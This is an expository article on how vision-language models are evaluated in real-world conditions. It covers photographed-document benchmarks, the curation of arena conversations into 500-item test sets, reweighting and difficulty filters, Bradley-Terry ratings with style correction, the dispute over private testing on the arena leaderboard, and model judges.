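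Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for documents in *WildDoc*. They took pages, charts and tables from three existing benchmarks, printed them and photographed each one four times, varying conditions such as lighting, angle and creases in the paper. The questions and answers stayed the same. All 20 models tested did worse on the photos. GPT-4o's score fell by an average of 35.3 points across the three document types, and its score on charts fell from 86.7 to 30.3.

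The photos were still readable. On a sample of 1,000 questions from one benchmark, DocVQA, people got 97.2% right from the photos and 98.1% from the original scans. The sample did not include charts, where many of the largest drops occurred, but inspectors checked that every photo contained the information needed for its questions.

In *DocIntent*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) later ran newer models on the same benchmark. The table shows scores for the DocVQA pages from 0 to 100, with partial credit for answers with small spelling differences.

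| Model | Clean pages | Photographed pages | Drop | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 54.3 | 41.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 63.2 | 28.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.5 | 80.3 | 15.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.4 | 81.0 | 11.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.3 | 82.5 | 12.8 | Huang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6 | 92.8 | 2.8 | Huang and colleagues |

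Photographing the pages also changed the ranking. Of the 20 models Wang and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro came sixth on clean pages and first on photographed ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from joint third to joint eleventh. The questions were identical, so the task mix can't explain the change. This is direct evidence that the second term of the formula can reorder models.

The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scores nearly as well on photographed pages as on clean ones, though its clean score comes from DocVQA's test set, which may not contain the same questions. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, scores 0.3 points lower than Gemini on clean pages but 10.3 points lower on photographed ones. Other newer models, including GPT-5.2 (66.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (63.4), still do badly on the photographed pages.

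Photographed charts are harder. The best newer model, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 66.7 on them. However, Doubao-1.5-pro scored 79.5 in the earlier study, while its successor scored 62.3 in the later one. The successor seems unlikely to be that much worse, so differences in prompts or image resizing may have affected the scores.

Average scores also hide how much a model's answer to the same question about the same page can depend on how someone held the phone to photograph it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 57.5 over all three document types but got a question right on all four photos only 30.5% of the time. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 83.0 and 75.5%.

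Repairing the photo before answering recovers some of the loss. In Huang and colleagues' method, the model checks whether it can answer from the original photo. If not, it picks a repair tool, such as one that removes blur, and undoes any repair that makes the relevant text harder to read. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average by 8.9 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 1.3. Running five repair tools on every photo lowered Gemini's average from 83.0 to about 79.

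### Staged photos and users' own

WildDoc's photographers followed set plans that spread the conditions fairly evenly, but a user who takes a blurred picture of a receipt can take another. The drops in models' scores therefore show how sensitive models are to poor photos but don't estimate the average loss in user traffic. *MDPBench* (2026) has two indoor photos and one outdoor photo of every document, but users probably take fewer than a third of their document photos outdoors.

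How researchers stage the photos may also matter a lot. Two test sets start from OmniDocBench, a test of converting pages into structured text. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) recaptures 1,355 pages under five conditions, including scanning, warping and photographing a screen. For Wild-OmniDocBench, from *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026), researchers folded and crumpled printouts before photographing them in varied light, and also photographed pages on screens. The system in the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) scores 95.2 on Real5-OmniDocBench and 87.9 on Wild-OmniDocBench. Differences in the underlying pages or the scoring may account for part of the gap.

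Photos that users took themselves avoid the problem. *MathScape* (2024) was an early set of 1,369 photographed maths problems. *MathReal* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by drawing its 2,000 school maths questions from 1.5 million photos uploaded by users. Its photos have blur, shadows, tilted pages, pupils' handwriting and text showing through from the other side of the paper.

For 175 of these questions, Feng and colleagues found a clean copy of the image on the web and gave both versions to 24 models. On average, the models scored 6.2 points higher on the clean copies. Llama 4 Maverick scored 13.3 points higher on them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.4 points lower. With only 175 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The average gap is much smaller than most of WildDoc's, but the tasks differ too much to say how much of this difference is due to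 staging.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because pupils' handwritten answers and marks on the figures sometimes gave useful hints that the clean copy lacked. Clean copies that are on the web may also have been in a model's training data, which would raise its scores on them.

Poor photography doesn't explain most of the errors on these questions, since the best score on the clean copies was only 63.6. Models also have to read the question from the picture, whereas many maths benchmarks provide it as text. Feng and colleagues tested how much this matters on 480 photos by adding different kinds of typed text. The table shows the average for 17 models and the results for three of them.

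| Input | Average | Grok-4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo only | 31.7 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 51.1 |
| Photo + question text typed out by the model itself | 32.2 | 9.7 | 15.0 | 59.3 |
| Photo + question text typed out by people | 44.4 | 45.8 | 36.5 | 62.0 |
| Photo + question text and figure description by people | 50.3 | 57.7 | 45.1 | 66.0 |

This is close to the control missing from the HAERAE-Vision experiment. When the models transcribed the question themselves, without outside help in reading it, their scores rose by an average of only 0.5 points. An accurate transcription by people added 12.7 points, and a description of the figure added another 5.9. Most of the benefit came from someone else reading the page correctly. The same may be true of many rewritten forum questions, although a page of maths usually has more text to misread than a photo of a ceiling.

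Reading ability also changed the ranking. Grok-4 came last of the 17 models when it had only the photo, but seventh when it also had the human transcription and description. Someone who chose it for its results on typed maths problems would have been badly misled if they wanted to photograph their homework. (These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read such pages much better.)

### Several images and wearable cameras

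People also share several pictures at once. *RealBench* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has 9,393 test items made from posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, with an average of 7.4 images each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 78.6% at finding the image that matched a piece of text, but 39.3% when it had to find several. GPT-4o was also asked to choose the right order for a post's shuffled images from four options, and it succeeded about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing.

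RealBench is only partly based on real use. The images and posts come from users, but GPT-4o helped turn them into test questions. Zhao and colleagues also favoured posts with more than 5,000 likes, whose images are probably better presented than those people send to an assistant.

People wearing camera glasses often can't frame a picture carefully. CRAG-MM, a 2025 benchmark from Meta, includes about 6,200 images from the wearer's point of view, with problems such as low light, blur and rotation. Some of its conversations have several turns, so a model may need to remember what an earlier question was about. As with WildDoc, the designers chose which problems to include, so a CRAG-MM score doesn't show how often wearers would run into them.

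## How user conversations are turned into a fixed test set

Researchers can start from a usage dataset, a collection of requests that people made for their own purposes, instead of choosing the conditions themselves. These datasets are too large to run on every new model, so researchers cut them down to a few hundred items by filtering, grouping and sampling. Each step of this process, called curation, can change the mix of tasks.

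### What "in the wild" can mean

Researchers often use "in the wild" for data that differs widely in how closely it reflects real use. Logged requests, like those from the WildVision and VisionArena sites, reflect it most closely. Public forum posts, like those in HAERAE-Vision, also come from people with a real problem, but the posters were writing for other people and could wait a day for an answer.

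Other test sets imitate user requests instead of collecting them. For *VisIT-Bench*, Bitton, Bansal and colleagues (2023) listed 70 kinds of task they thought models should handle, such as home renovation and gardening tips. For 45 of them, crowdworkers looked at an example and wrote a similar request about a freely licensed picture. The other 25 are older benchmark tasks reworded as chat requests. One of the 592 items asks for a catchy country-song title based on the advice printed on a jeep's wheel cover. A user might well ask for that, but the researchers started with ten pictures for every kind of task, so the mix doesn't reflect how often users make each kind of request.

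The way Bitton and colleagues made reference answers also affected which requests they kept. GPT-4 wrote each answer from a detailed description of the picture, and the researchers dropped the request if human checkers found the answer wrong. This removed 8.5% of the requests with one image and 37% of those with several. One of the removed requests was a question about a chess position.

For *MixEval-X*, Ni, Song and colleagues (2024) chose questions from existing benchmarks in proportion to how often people ask similar ones. They trained a language model that found two million user questions in part of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Another model picked out the questions that involve images or other media. A program then matched each of these to the benchmark question with the most similar wording, and took that benchmark question along with its picture and answer. The main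 image set has 2,000 items.

This method tries to correct the task mix, the first term of the two-part formula. It does not change the second term, because the wording and pictures still come from benchmarks. It can also select only questions that benchmarks already contain, so if a user wants a working game built from a mockup, the closest match might be a question about redrawing a plot.

Ni and colleagues report that their test set is closer to the web questions than any other benchmark they compared. They measured this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent content so that similar items get similar numbers. But they had also used text embeddings to choose the items, so a good result was almost guaranteed. Agreement with arena votes is a more independent check.

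The hardest case for the label comes from speech recognition. One benchmark has "in the wild" in its name, but 3,500 of its 5,000 samples are synthetic and the other 1,500 are recordings of just 16 speakers. Here the phrase refers to difficult conditions, such as echo and background noise, and not to where the speech came from. The difference matters for the results. With background noise, GPT-4o's transcription model has an error rate of 13% on the recordings and 46% on the synthetic samples, while the figures for another model, Kimi-Audio, are 35% and 15%. The better model on one kind of sample is the worse one on the other. (The noise category has only 500 samples in total, so a few disastrous transcripts may explain part of this.)

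For the image test sets, it helps to ask separately where the words, the pictures and the mix came from.

| Test set | Wording | Pictures | Task mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision-Bench, VisionArena-Bench | Arena users | Arena users | Arena requests, changed by filtering and sampling |
| HAERAE-Vision | Forum users, with some editing | Forum users | Forum posts, changed by filtering |
| MixEval-X | Existing benchmarks | Existing benchmarks | Questions on web pages |
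| VisIT-Bench | Crowdworkers or existing datasets | Free image library or existing datasets | The researchers' list |

### Two sets of 500 arena requests

To build WildVision-Bench, Lu and colleagues used a detector to remove unsafe user images, removed duplicate images, and then sampled 500 items for diversity. They don't report how many items each step removed or how they measured diversity, so it is hard to determine how the process affected the task mix.

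The first two steps have some predictable effects. Lu and colleagues list safety among the common kinds of failure on their site, including models that are too strict or too lax with explicit images. WildVision-Bench can't test for either problem because it leaves out those images.

Removing duplicates probably changed much more. When Chou and colleagues compared public chat datasets, they found only about 33 different images per 100 conversations in WildVision's general chats, and 56 per 100 in its battles, where users compare two models. Some of WildVision's topic clusters were very narrow, such as rice leaf diseases, and contained many copies of the same prompt. Counting every copy would let a few images dominate the test. But if many people ask about the same thing, removing duplicates also removes evidence of how often they ask about it.

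Chou and colleagues describe the construction of VisionArena-Bench in more detail:

1. They kept only conversations with a single user message, because in a second message the user may be correcting the model's first answer.
2. They dropped conversations that weren't in English, since they couldn't check the quality of those themselves.
3. They used CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, to make one embedding of each picture and one of each request, and averaged the two.
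4. They compressed the averaged embeddings to fewer dimensions and grouped nearby ones into clusters.
5. They sampled evenly across the clusters to get 500 requests.

The first two steps remove multi-turn and non-English conversations, which may affect some models' scores more than others. On the live site, three Claude models had higher ratings in multi-turn conversations than overall, and the Gemini models did worse outside English. A test set of single-turn English requests might therefore slightly underrate Claude and slightly overrate Gemini. Chou and colleagues' results date from 2024, so the direction of these effects may be different for current models.

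Averaging the embeddings lets both the picture and the words affect the grouping. "What is this?" asked about a mushroom can end up in a different cluster from the same question about a circuit diagram. But two people might upload similar spreadsheets, one wanting the total of a column and the other wanting the table as a web page. The similar pictures can put both requests in the same cluster even though the tasks have little in common. The clusters are closer to topics than to tasks, so a test set that covers them evenly may not cover tasks evenly.

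The clustering method, HDBSCAN, also leaves items unassigned when they don't fit any group. If the sampling skipped these items, the most unusual requests could not have been selected.

The mix of requests had already changed before any of these steps. Users who chatted directly with one model asked for more help with coding, homework and diagrams, while battles had more captioning, humour and creative writing. Chou and colleagues suspect that people in direct chat were using expensive models for free to get their daily work done. Combining the two kinds of conversation in different proportions would give different clusters. The release also left out pictures with faces for privacy reasons, so requests about people are scarce.

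### Restoring the original shares

Even sampling flattens frequencies: a popular cluster gets as many test items as a rare one. An evaluator who knows each cluster's share of traffic can correct for this by weighting the items:

> weight = cluster's share of traffic ÷ cluster's share of test items

Suppose one cluster accounts for 20% of traffic but only 10 of the 500 test items, or 2%. Each of its items gets a weight of 20 ÷ 2, or 10. The other 490 items represent the remaining 80% of traffic, so their average weight is 80 ÷ 98, or about 0.82. If a model scores 50 on the popular cluster and 80 on everything else, its plain average is 79.4 and its weighted average is 74.0.

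The correction makes the result noisier, because a fifth of the score now depends on ten items. The usual formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

> (Σ weight)² ÷ Σ weight² = 500² ÷ (10 × 10² + 490 × 0.82²) ≈ 188

The 500 weighted items estimate the overall average about as precisely as 188 items drawn at random. If the model gets about half the items right, the standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary from one sample to another, is 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for 500 random items. A random sample is therefore better for someone who mainly wants the average in real use. Sampling equally from each kind of request is more useful for finding out what a model does on rare kinds.

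Weighting also can't make up for kinds of requests that the filters removed completely. VisionArena-Bench has no follow-up questions and no requests in Korean or Russian, so there are no such items to weight.

### From 86,052 forum posts to 653 questions

Choi and colleagues removed far more than either arena benchmark had to. Their collection already favoured posts with an accepted answer or a lot of views and comments. The table shows how many posts were left after each filter, in total and for four of the sources. (The coding column combines three forums, and the total also includes forums on biology, gaming and computer hardware.)

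| Stage | All posts | Removed | General Q&A | Coding | Business | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 86,052 | | 31,484 | 27,896 | 20,000 | 3,090 |
| Content filter | 43,381 | 49.6% | 10,495 | 8,369 | 20,000 | 3,090 |
| Difficulty filter | 5,360 | 87.6% | 1,404 | 837 | 578 | 2,234 |
| Image check | 1,040 | 80.6% | 648 | 198 | 62 | 8 |
| Human review | 713 | 31.4% | 441 | 135 | 42 | 6 |
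| Final set | 653 | 8.4% | | | | |

In the content filter, GPT-4o removed political, religious, sexual and hateful material, along with questions about self-harm. It also removed subjective questions, such as which of two outfits looks nicer, and questions whose answer changes over time, such as whether a shop is open now. Removing these questions makes scoring easier because they have no fixed correct answer. But people do ask assistants for opinions and current information, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well models handle either.

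Some of the counts may be quotas or estimates, because judging posts one by one would rarely produce such round fractions. The content filter kept every post from the business, fitness and biology forums, a third of those from the general Q&A site, and 30% of those from the coding and hardware forums. The difficulty filter then kept 10% of the remaining coding and hardware posts.

For the difficulty filter, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 answered each question, and a program scored how closely the meaning of each answer overlapped with the forum's answer. If the average was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the question was out. The top score of 48.5% therefore doesn't imply a failure rate of about half on ordinary forum questions. Suppose a newer model scores 48% on the questions that survived this filter and would score 90% on those it removed. Its average over all the questions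 that reached the filter would be 85%:

> 0.124 × 48 + 0.876 × 90 ≈ 85

A score of 70% on the removed questions would bring the average to 67%. Nobody has reported newer models' scores on those questions, so the true average is unknown, but it is probably well above 48%.

A question can also have a low overlap score without being hard. The models may have given a good answer that differed from the forum's, or the forum's answer may have been poor. The filter keeps these questions along with the hard ones, so doubtful reference answers make up a larger share of the set that goes on to human review than they did before filtering.

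The English pilot gives another reason to distrust overlap as a measure of difficulty. The difficulty filter removed only 131 of its 2,457 questions, about 5%. GPT-5 later scored 61% on the English set and 48% on the Korean one, even though the low removal rate suggested that the English questions were much harder for the older models. Stack Exchange answers are often long and detailed, which may have kept the overlap low even when a model was right. The two sets also went through very different selection, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to language or culture alone.

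The filters removed very different shares of posts from different forums. Fitness posts made up 3.6% of the collection, 42% of what survived the difficulty filter, and under 1% of what survived the image check. The difficulty filter alone removed 97% of the business forum's posts. Weighting the final questions by each forum's share of the collection wouldn't restore a natural mix, because the researchers decided how much to collect. The business forum's total of exactly 20,000, for example, looks like a cap. Weighting would also leave about six questions to represent the whole fitness forum.

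In the last step, seven Korean annotators reviewed the questions, pictures and model-written checklists, and dropped any item that even one of them flagged. They also rewrote some questions they found unclear, although the benchmark is about unclear questions. Some of the "original" wordings are therefore clearer than the posts they came from, so the measured benefit of the fully explicit versions may be slightly too small.

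### Why the image has to matter

The image check removed four-fifths of the questions that reached it. Builders use such a check because models can often answer benchmark questions without seeing the pictures. In 2024, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* reported that Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU from text alone. The version that could see the pictures scored 44.4%, and random guessing would get 22.1%. Some benchmark questions contained their own answer, such as one about the shape of "the round dirt circle", and others needed only general knowledge, such as the capital of Nebraska. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, 57% of the questions were answered correctly by at least six of eight text-only models.

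A model can do well on such a test because its language model is strong or because it memorised the questions, and a developer might then credit the gain to better vision. The same researchers built MMStar to prevent this. They started with 22,401 questions from six benchmarks and kept the 11,607 that at most two of eight text-only models answered correctly. People then chose 1,500 of these, 250 for each of six abilities. Text-only models scored about the same as random guessing on MMStar, or worse. These models are long out of date, but benchmark builders still use the same kind of test.

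Choi and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer each question with and without the picture. If the picture didn't improve the answer by at least one point out of ten, they dropped the question. In the English pilot, the same check removed 62% of the remaining questions, mostly because the picture only illustrated what the text had already explained. But real users who describe a problem fully and add a photo still need a good answer, and a model could get it wrong by giving too much weight to something irrelevant in the photo.

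In Ye and colleagues' audit, annotators thought that only about 30% of Copilot image sessions needed the image, which suggests that a strict rule would discard a lot of traffic. It wouldn't necessarily discard all of the other 70%, though. The annotators considered whether a task could be done from text, and a user could have typed out the error message in a screenshot. Choi and colleagues' check removes the image without adding the text it contained. A question like "How do I fix this?" then can't be answered, so the screenshot would pass the check.

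This check also depends on the model that runs it. If Gemini 2.0 Flash can't interpret a picture, it will answer equally badly with and without it, so the question will seem not to need the picture. The difficulty filter had already removed most of the questions that models answered well, so the model probably often failed both ways. The check may have removed some of the questions that most depend on seeing well. Having people judge a sample of the 4,320 rejected questions would show how often this happened.

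### The case for a small, hard set

Benchmark builders don't usually claim that their test sets are representative of real traffic. Lu and colleagues wanted WildVision-Bench to be "challenging and natural", and Chou and colleagues wanted a quick, cheap test for developers who can't wait weeks for arena votes. A random sample of traffic is often an inefficient way to compare models, because questions that every model gets right don't help to separate them, and neither do near-duplicate requests.

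Testing only on hard requests can make a difference between two models easier to detect. As a rough example, suppose 12.4% of requests are hard, the share that survived HAERAE-Vision's difficulty filter, and two models answer all the others correctly. On the hard ones, Model A is right 50% of the time and Model B 40%. A random sample of 500 requests would contain about 62 hard ones, so A would lead by only 1.2 points overall. If the two models' errors are independent, that lead is about 1.1 standard errors and could easily be chance. On 500 hard requests, A would lead by 10 points, or 3.2 standard errors. A random sample would need about 4,000 requests to give the same precision.

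*MixEval* (2024), the text-only predecessor of MixEval-X, shows this kind of effect. The scores of nine leading models spanned 7.1 points on its full set, from 81.7 to 88.8, and 11.8 points on its hard subset, from 52.9 to 64.7. But selecting for difficulty also changed the mix of questions. The share from TriviaQA, a trivia test, fell from 31% to 27%, and the share from DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic, rose from 12% to 17%. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from first on the full set to third on the hard subset, while GPT-4o rose from third to first.

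For images the benefit is less clear, because harder questions can lower every model's score without widening the gaps between models. On MixEval-X, the scores of the top five models spanned 2.7 points on the main image set and 4.0 on the hard one, but those of the top ten spanned almost the same range on both (8.8 and 8.7). The hard set also has half as many items, so its scores are noisier.

A hard set can also clearly favor the model that does worse over all requests. If Model A from the earlier calculation made mistakes on 3% of the easy requests and Model B made none, A would still win clearly on the hard set. But B would be right on 92.6% of all requests and A on 91.2%, because easy requests are much more common. An evaluator would need a random sample of about 1,800 requests for B's lead to reach two standard errors. That is nearly four times the size of either arena benchmark, and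 both models would get most of those requests right.

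## User votes as a measure of quality, and how well test sets reproduce them

WildVision and VisionArena both argue that their 500-request benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order as thousands of users do. How much this agreement matters depends on what the users' votes measure and which models are compared.

### From votes to ratings

In an arena battle, the user can vote for either answer, call it a tie or mark both answers as bad. Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. WildVision and Chatbot Arena, the site behind VisionArena, therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a rating, R, and predicts the chance that one beats another from the difference between their ratings:

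> P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) ÷ 400))

A program finds the Bradley-Terry ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, while a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time and one with a 200-point lead 76%. Leads add up, so the method can compare models that were never paired in a vote. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula, but they depend on the order of the games because they change after each one. The program calculates Bradley-Terry ratings from all the votes at once, so the order of the votes doesn't affect them.

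The prediction can be well off for a particular pair. In WildVision's ranking of May 2024, GPT-4o had a rating of 1235 and GPT-4V, the second-best model, had 1132. A lead of 103 points implies that GPT-4o should win about 64% of the time:

> 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−103 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.64

But Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o won 77% of its battles against GPT-4V. (Anyone checking this should use 10 as the base. The launch post for Chatbot Arena's image battles, by Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, in *The Multimodal Arena is Here!*, prints the formula with e instead, which would give 56%.)

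Ties could explain much of the difference. When Lu and colleagues fitted the ratings, they counted half of the ties as wins for one side and half as wins for the other. The 77% probably leaves ties out, as such figures usually do. On the whole site, 28.5% of votes were either ties or "both bad". If the share was the same for this pair and all those votes counted as half a win each, GPT-4o's result would fall to 69%:

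> 0.715 × 77 + 0.285 × 50 ≈ 69

If the 77% already includes ties in the total, though, counting them as half wins would make the gap wider.

The rest could be chance. GPT-4o had been in only 434 battles, or about 21 per opponent if the site had spread them evenly. With 21 battles, the standard error of a 64% win rate is about 10 points, so even 77% would not be unusual. The difference would not reach two standard errors until nearly 60 battles.

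The two figures could differ even with unlimited votes. GPT-4o's rating comes from its battles with every opponent, and a single number can't show that a model does especially well against one of them. The 103 points are better read as a summary of how the two models did against all opponents.

Ratings are also purely relative. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would change none of the predictions, so a high rating doesn't mean that the model's answers were good enough. In VisionArena's battles, users marked both answers as bad for 31% of homework requests and 29% of coding requests, compared with 11% of caption requests, so even the top model for homework could fail often.

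### What users reward

Chou and colleagues asked four PhD students to vote on 516 English battles, chosen to cover every pair of models. Ratings based on the students' votes and those based on users' votes had a rank correlation of 0.87. In a comparison of individual votes on 100 battles, users agreed with the experts 72% of the time and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time, leaving out ties. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. On so few battles, gaps this small could easily be due to chance, so users may agree with an expert about as often as another expert would. Lu and colleagues got a similar result on WildVision, where users agreed with two experts on 72.5% of 100 samples.

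If the disagreements are random, they mostly average out over thousands of votes, pulling the ratings closer together without favouring any model. A shared bias is more serious, and comparing users with experts won't reveal it if both groups have it. Votes are also limited by what the voters know. Someone who asks for a translation of a foreign street sign usually can't tell which of two fluent translations is right. Chou and colleagues stress that their votes measure preference, not factual accuracy.

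One bias is easy to measure. Users tend to prefer longer answers, and Chou and colleagues estimated by how much by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

> log-odds that i beats j = βᵢ − βⱼ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here β is a model's strength, which is its rating rescaled so that one unit equals about 174 rating points. Each z is the difference between the two answers in a style feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each γ is the weight of that feature. The program estimates the weights and strengths together from the votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the same correction for text chat in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They divide the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so answers of 500 and 520 words count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 words count as very different.

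In VisionArena, answer length had a weight of 0.27 overall, 0.46 for captions, 0.36 for creative writing and 0.19 for homework. One unit of the scaled length difference therefore has the same effect as a lead of 47 points overall, and 80 points for captions. Length had the largest weight in every category except identifying things in the picture, where the number of specific names in an answer mattered more to users. Chou and colleagues suggest that most models describe the main content of a picture correctly, so users choose between captions by style. The low share of "both bad" votes for captions is consistent with this explanation.

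Correcting for length and formatting lowered the rankings of InternVL2, Reka Flash and LLaVA 1.6 in most categories and raised those of Claude 3 Haiku and MiniCPM. The order changed most for captions, humour and requests in Vietnamese. Before the correction, InternVL2 ranked seventh for captions and ninth overall. Its larger version wrote the longest answers of the 16 models tested on VisionArena-Bench, averaging 515 tokens (word pieces), compared with 155 for Claude 3 Haiku. In text chat, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

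The corrected ranking still doesn't measure substance alone. A maths answer that shows its working is longer and more likely to be right than one that doesn't, so the correction may take away credit the model deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that randomised trials would be needed to settle it. The correction also doesn't account for features outside its formula. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) has since tested a version that includes emoji and emotional tone, and the rival ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also adjusts for loading time. A corrected rating estimates which model users would prefer if the answers matched on the listed features. This is useful, but it differs from which model they prefer given the answers they actually get, including their length.

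Companies can also build a model to suit voters. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the text arena. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### The dispute over private testing

The same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Their evidence covers 243 models and two million battles, and comes mainly from text chat. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models in the ranking.

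Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. Companies could enter unreleased models under false names, see the scores, and publish only the best. The researchers found 27 such models from Meta in the month before the Llama 4 launch, and another 16 on the vision ranking. To show that this gives an advantage, they entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small model from Cohere. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

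The operators replied, correctly, that this difference was within the margin of error. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is only about one standard error. But a company that can choose which score to publish will choose the higher one, and so benefits from the error. With margins like these, the best of 27 identical copies of a model would score about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of battles, but it is enough to pass several models where the ranking is crowded.

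Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing different versions of a model. Their paper estimates a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which is hard to reconcile. Arena objected that these estimates depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Its own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. This is compatible with the 20-point figure, because more votes mean a smaller margin of error.

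New votes correct for lucky scores, but they don't remove the advantage gained by choosing between versions that really differ. Two candidate versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059. Arena says testing has the benefit of helping companies find their best model. This is true for people whose requests resemble those on the site, but the version that arena users like most may not be the best one for others.

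Singh and colleagues also argued that access to arena data helps companies train their models for the arena. They estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. In their experiment, raising the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a text test set drawn from the arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human votes.

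Chou and colleagues had found something similar with images. They trained Llama 3.2 11B on 100,000 VisionArena conversations and compared it with Meta's chat version, which had about 30 times as much training data. Their version scored higher than Meta's on WildVision-Bench (56.9 against 47.2) but lower on MMMU (43.0 against 50.7). Arena's objection applies to this result too, because WildVision-Bench also uses a model judge. Still, training on arena conversations seems to help most with arena-like requests.

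Both sides are partly right about whether private testing was secret. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, published a policy in March 2024 that describes anonymous tests with results shared privately. But in its reply Arena promised to state in future that companies may test several versions, which suggests that the old policy hadn't made this clear. Arena also said that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. By May 2025 the site had run over 300 pre-release tests.

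Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the current rules, which date from April 2026 and meet some of the five demands that Singh and colleagues made.

| Demand | Rules of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | No. Arena shares private results only with the company |
| Set a public limit on private versions | No fixed number. Companies may test several, as capacity allows |
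| Retire open and proprietary models equally | No such rule. Reasons for retirement include newer versions and cheaper, better rivals |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
| List all retired models | Yes |

Arena lists a public model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. If the model was tested privately first, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. Arena also gives less weight to common kinds of battles, so that frequent appearances don't distort the ratings. This weighting doesn't change how much data each company receives.

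Other changes affect what the vision ranking measures. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has limited the influence of repeated prompts since July 2025, which removes about 10% of votes. Since September 2025 it has also excluded image-generation requests sent to models that can't generate images. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of direct chats into battles, and in May it began counting the votes from them. These battles involve longer and harder requests, with more coding. They also introduced two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to. Arena corrects for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, as it does for style. Because the mix of tasks changed, a model's rating may have moved in 2026 even if the model and users' tastes stayed the same.

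### Replacing voters with a model

A model judge can replace the voters and give results much sooner. WildVision-Bench and VisionArena-Bench both use GPT-4o as the judge. For each of the 500 requests, it compares the new model's answer with one from a fixed reference model and rates the new answer as much better, better, about equal, worse or much worse. The reference model is Claude 3 Sonnet for WildVision-Bench and GPT-4 Turbo for VisionArena-Bench. In VisionArena-Bench, the judge first writes its own answer to the request, then judges each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. The benchmark then uses the Bradley-Terry method to turn the verdicts into ratings.

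Lu and colleagues tested an earlier judge, GPT-4V, on battles that users had already voted on. When it had to choose either the left or the right answer, it agreed with the user 78% of the time, about as often as users and experts agree. When it could also choose a tie or "both bad", agreement fell to 57%. The judge sometimes failed to recognize that both answers were bad, possibly because it misread the picture.

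A judge can reproduce the users' ranking fairly well and still rate some models quite differently than users do. The table compares two estimates of how often a model beats Claude 3 Sonnet. The first is calculated from the arena ratings, and the second from the judge's verdicts on WildVision-Bench, with ties counted as half a win.

| Model | From user votes | From the judge | Average answer (tokens) |
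|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 82% | 157 |
| GPT-4V | 62% | 74% | 140 |
| Reka Flash | 59% | 62% | 181 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 58% | 120 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 52% | 35% | 66 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 52% | 52% | 165 |
| CogVLM | 46% | 32% | 63 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 44% | 35% | 97 |

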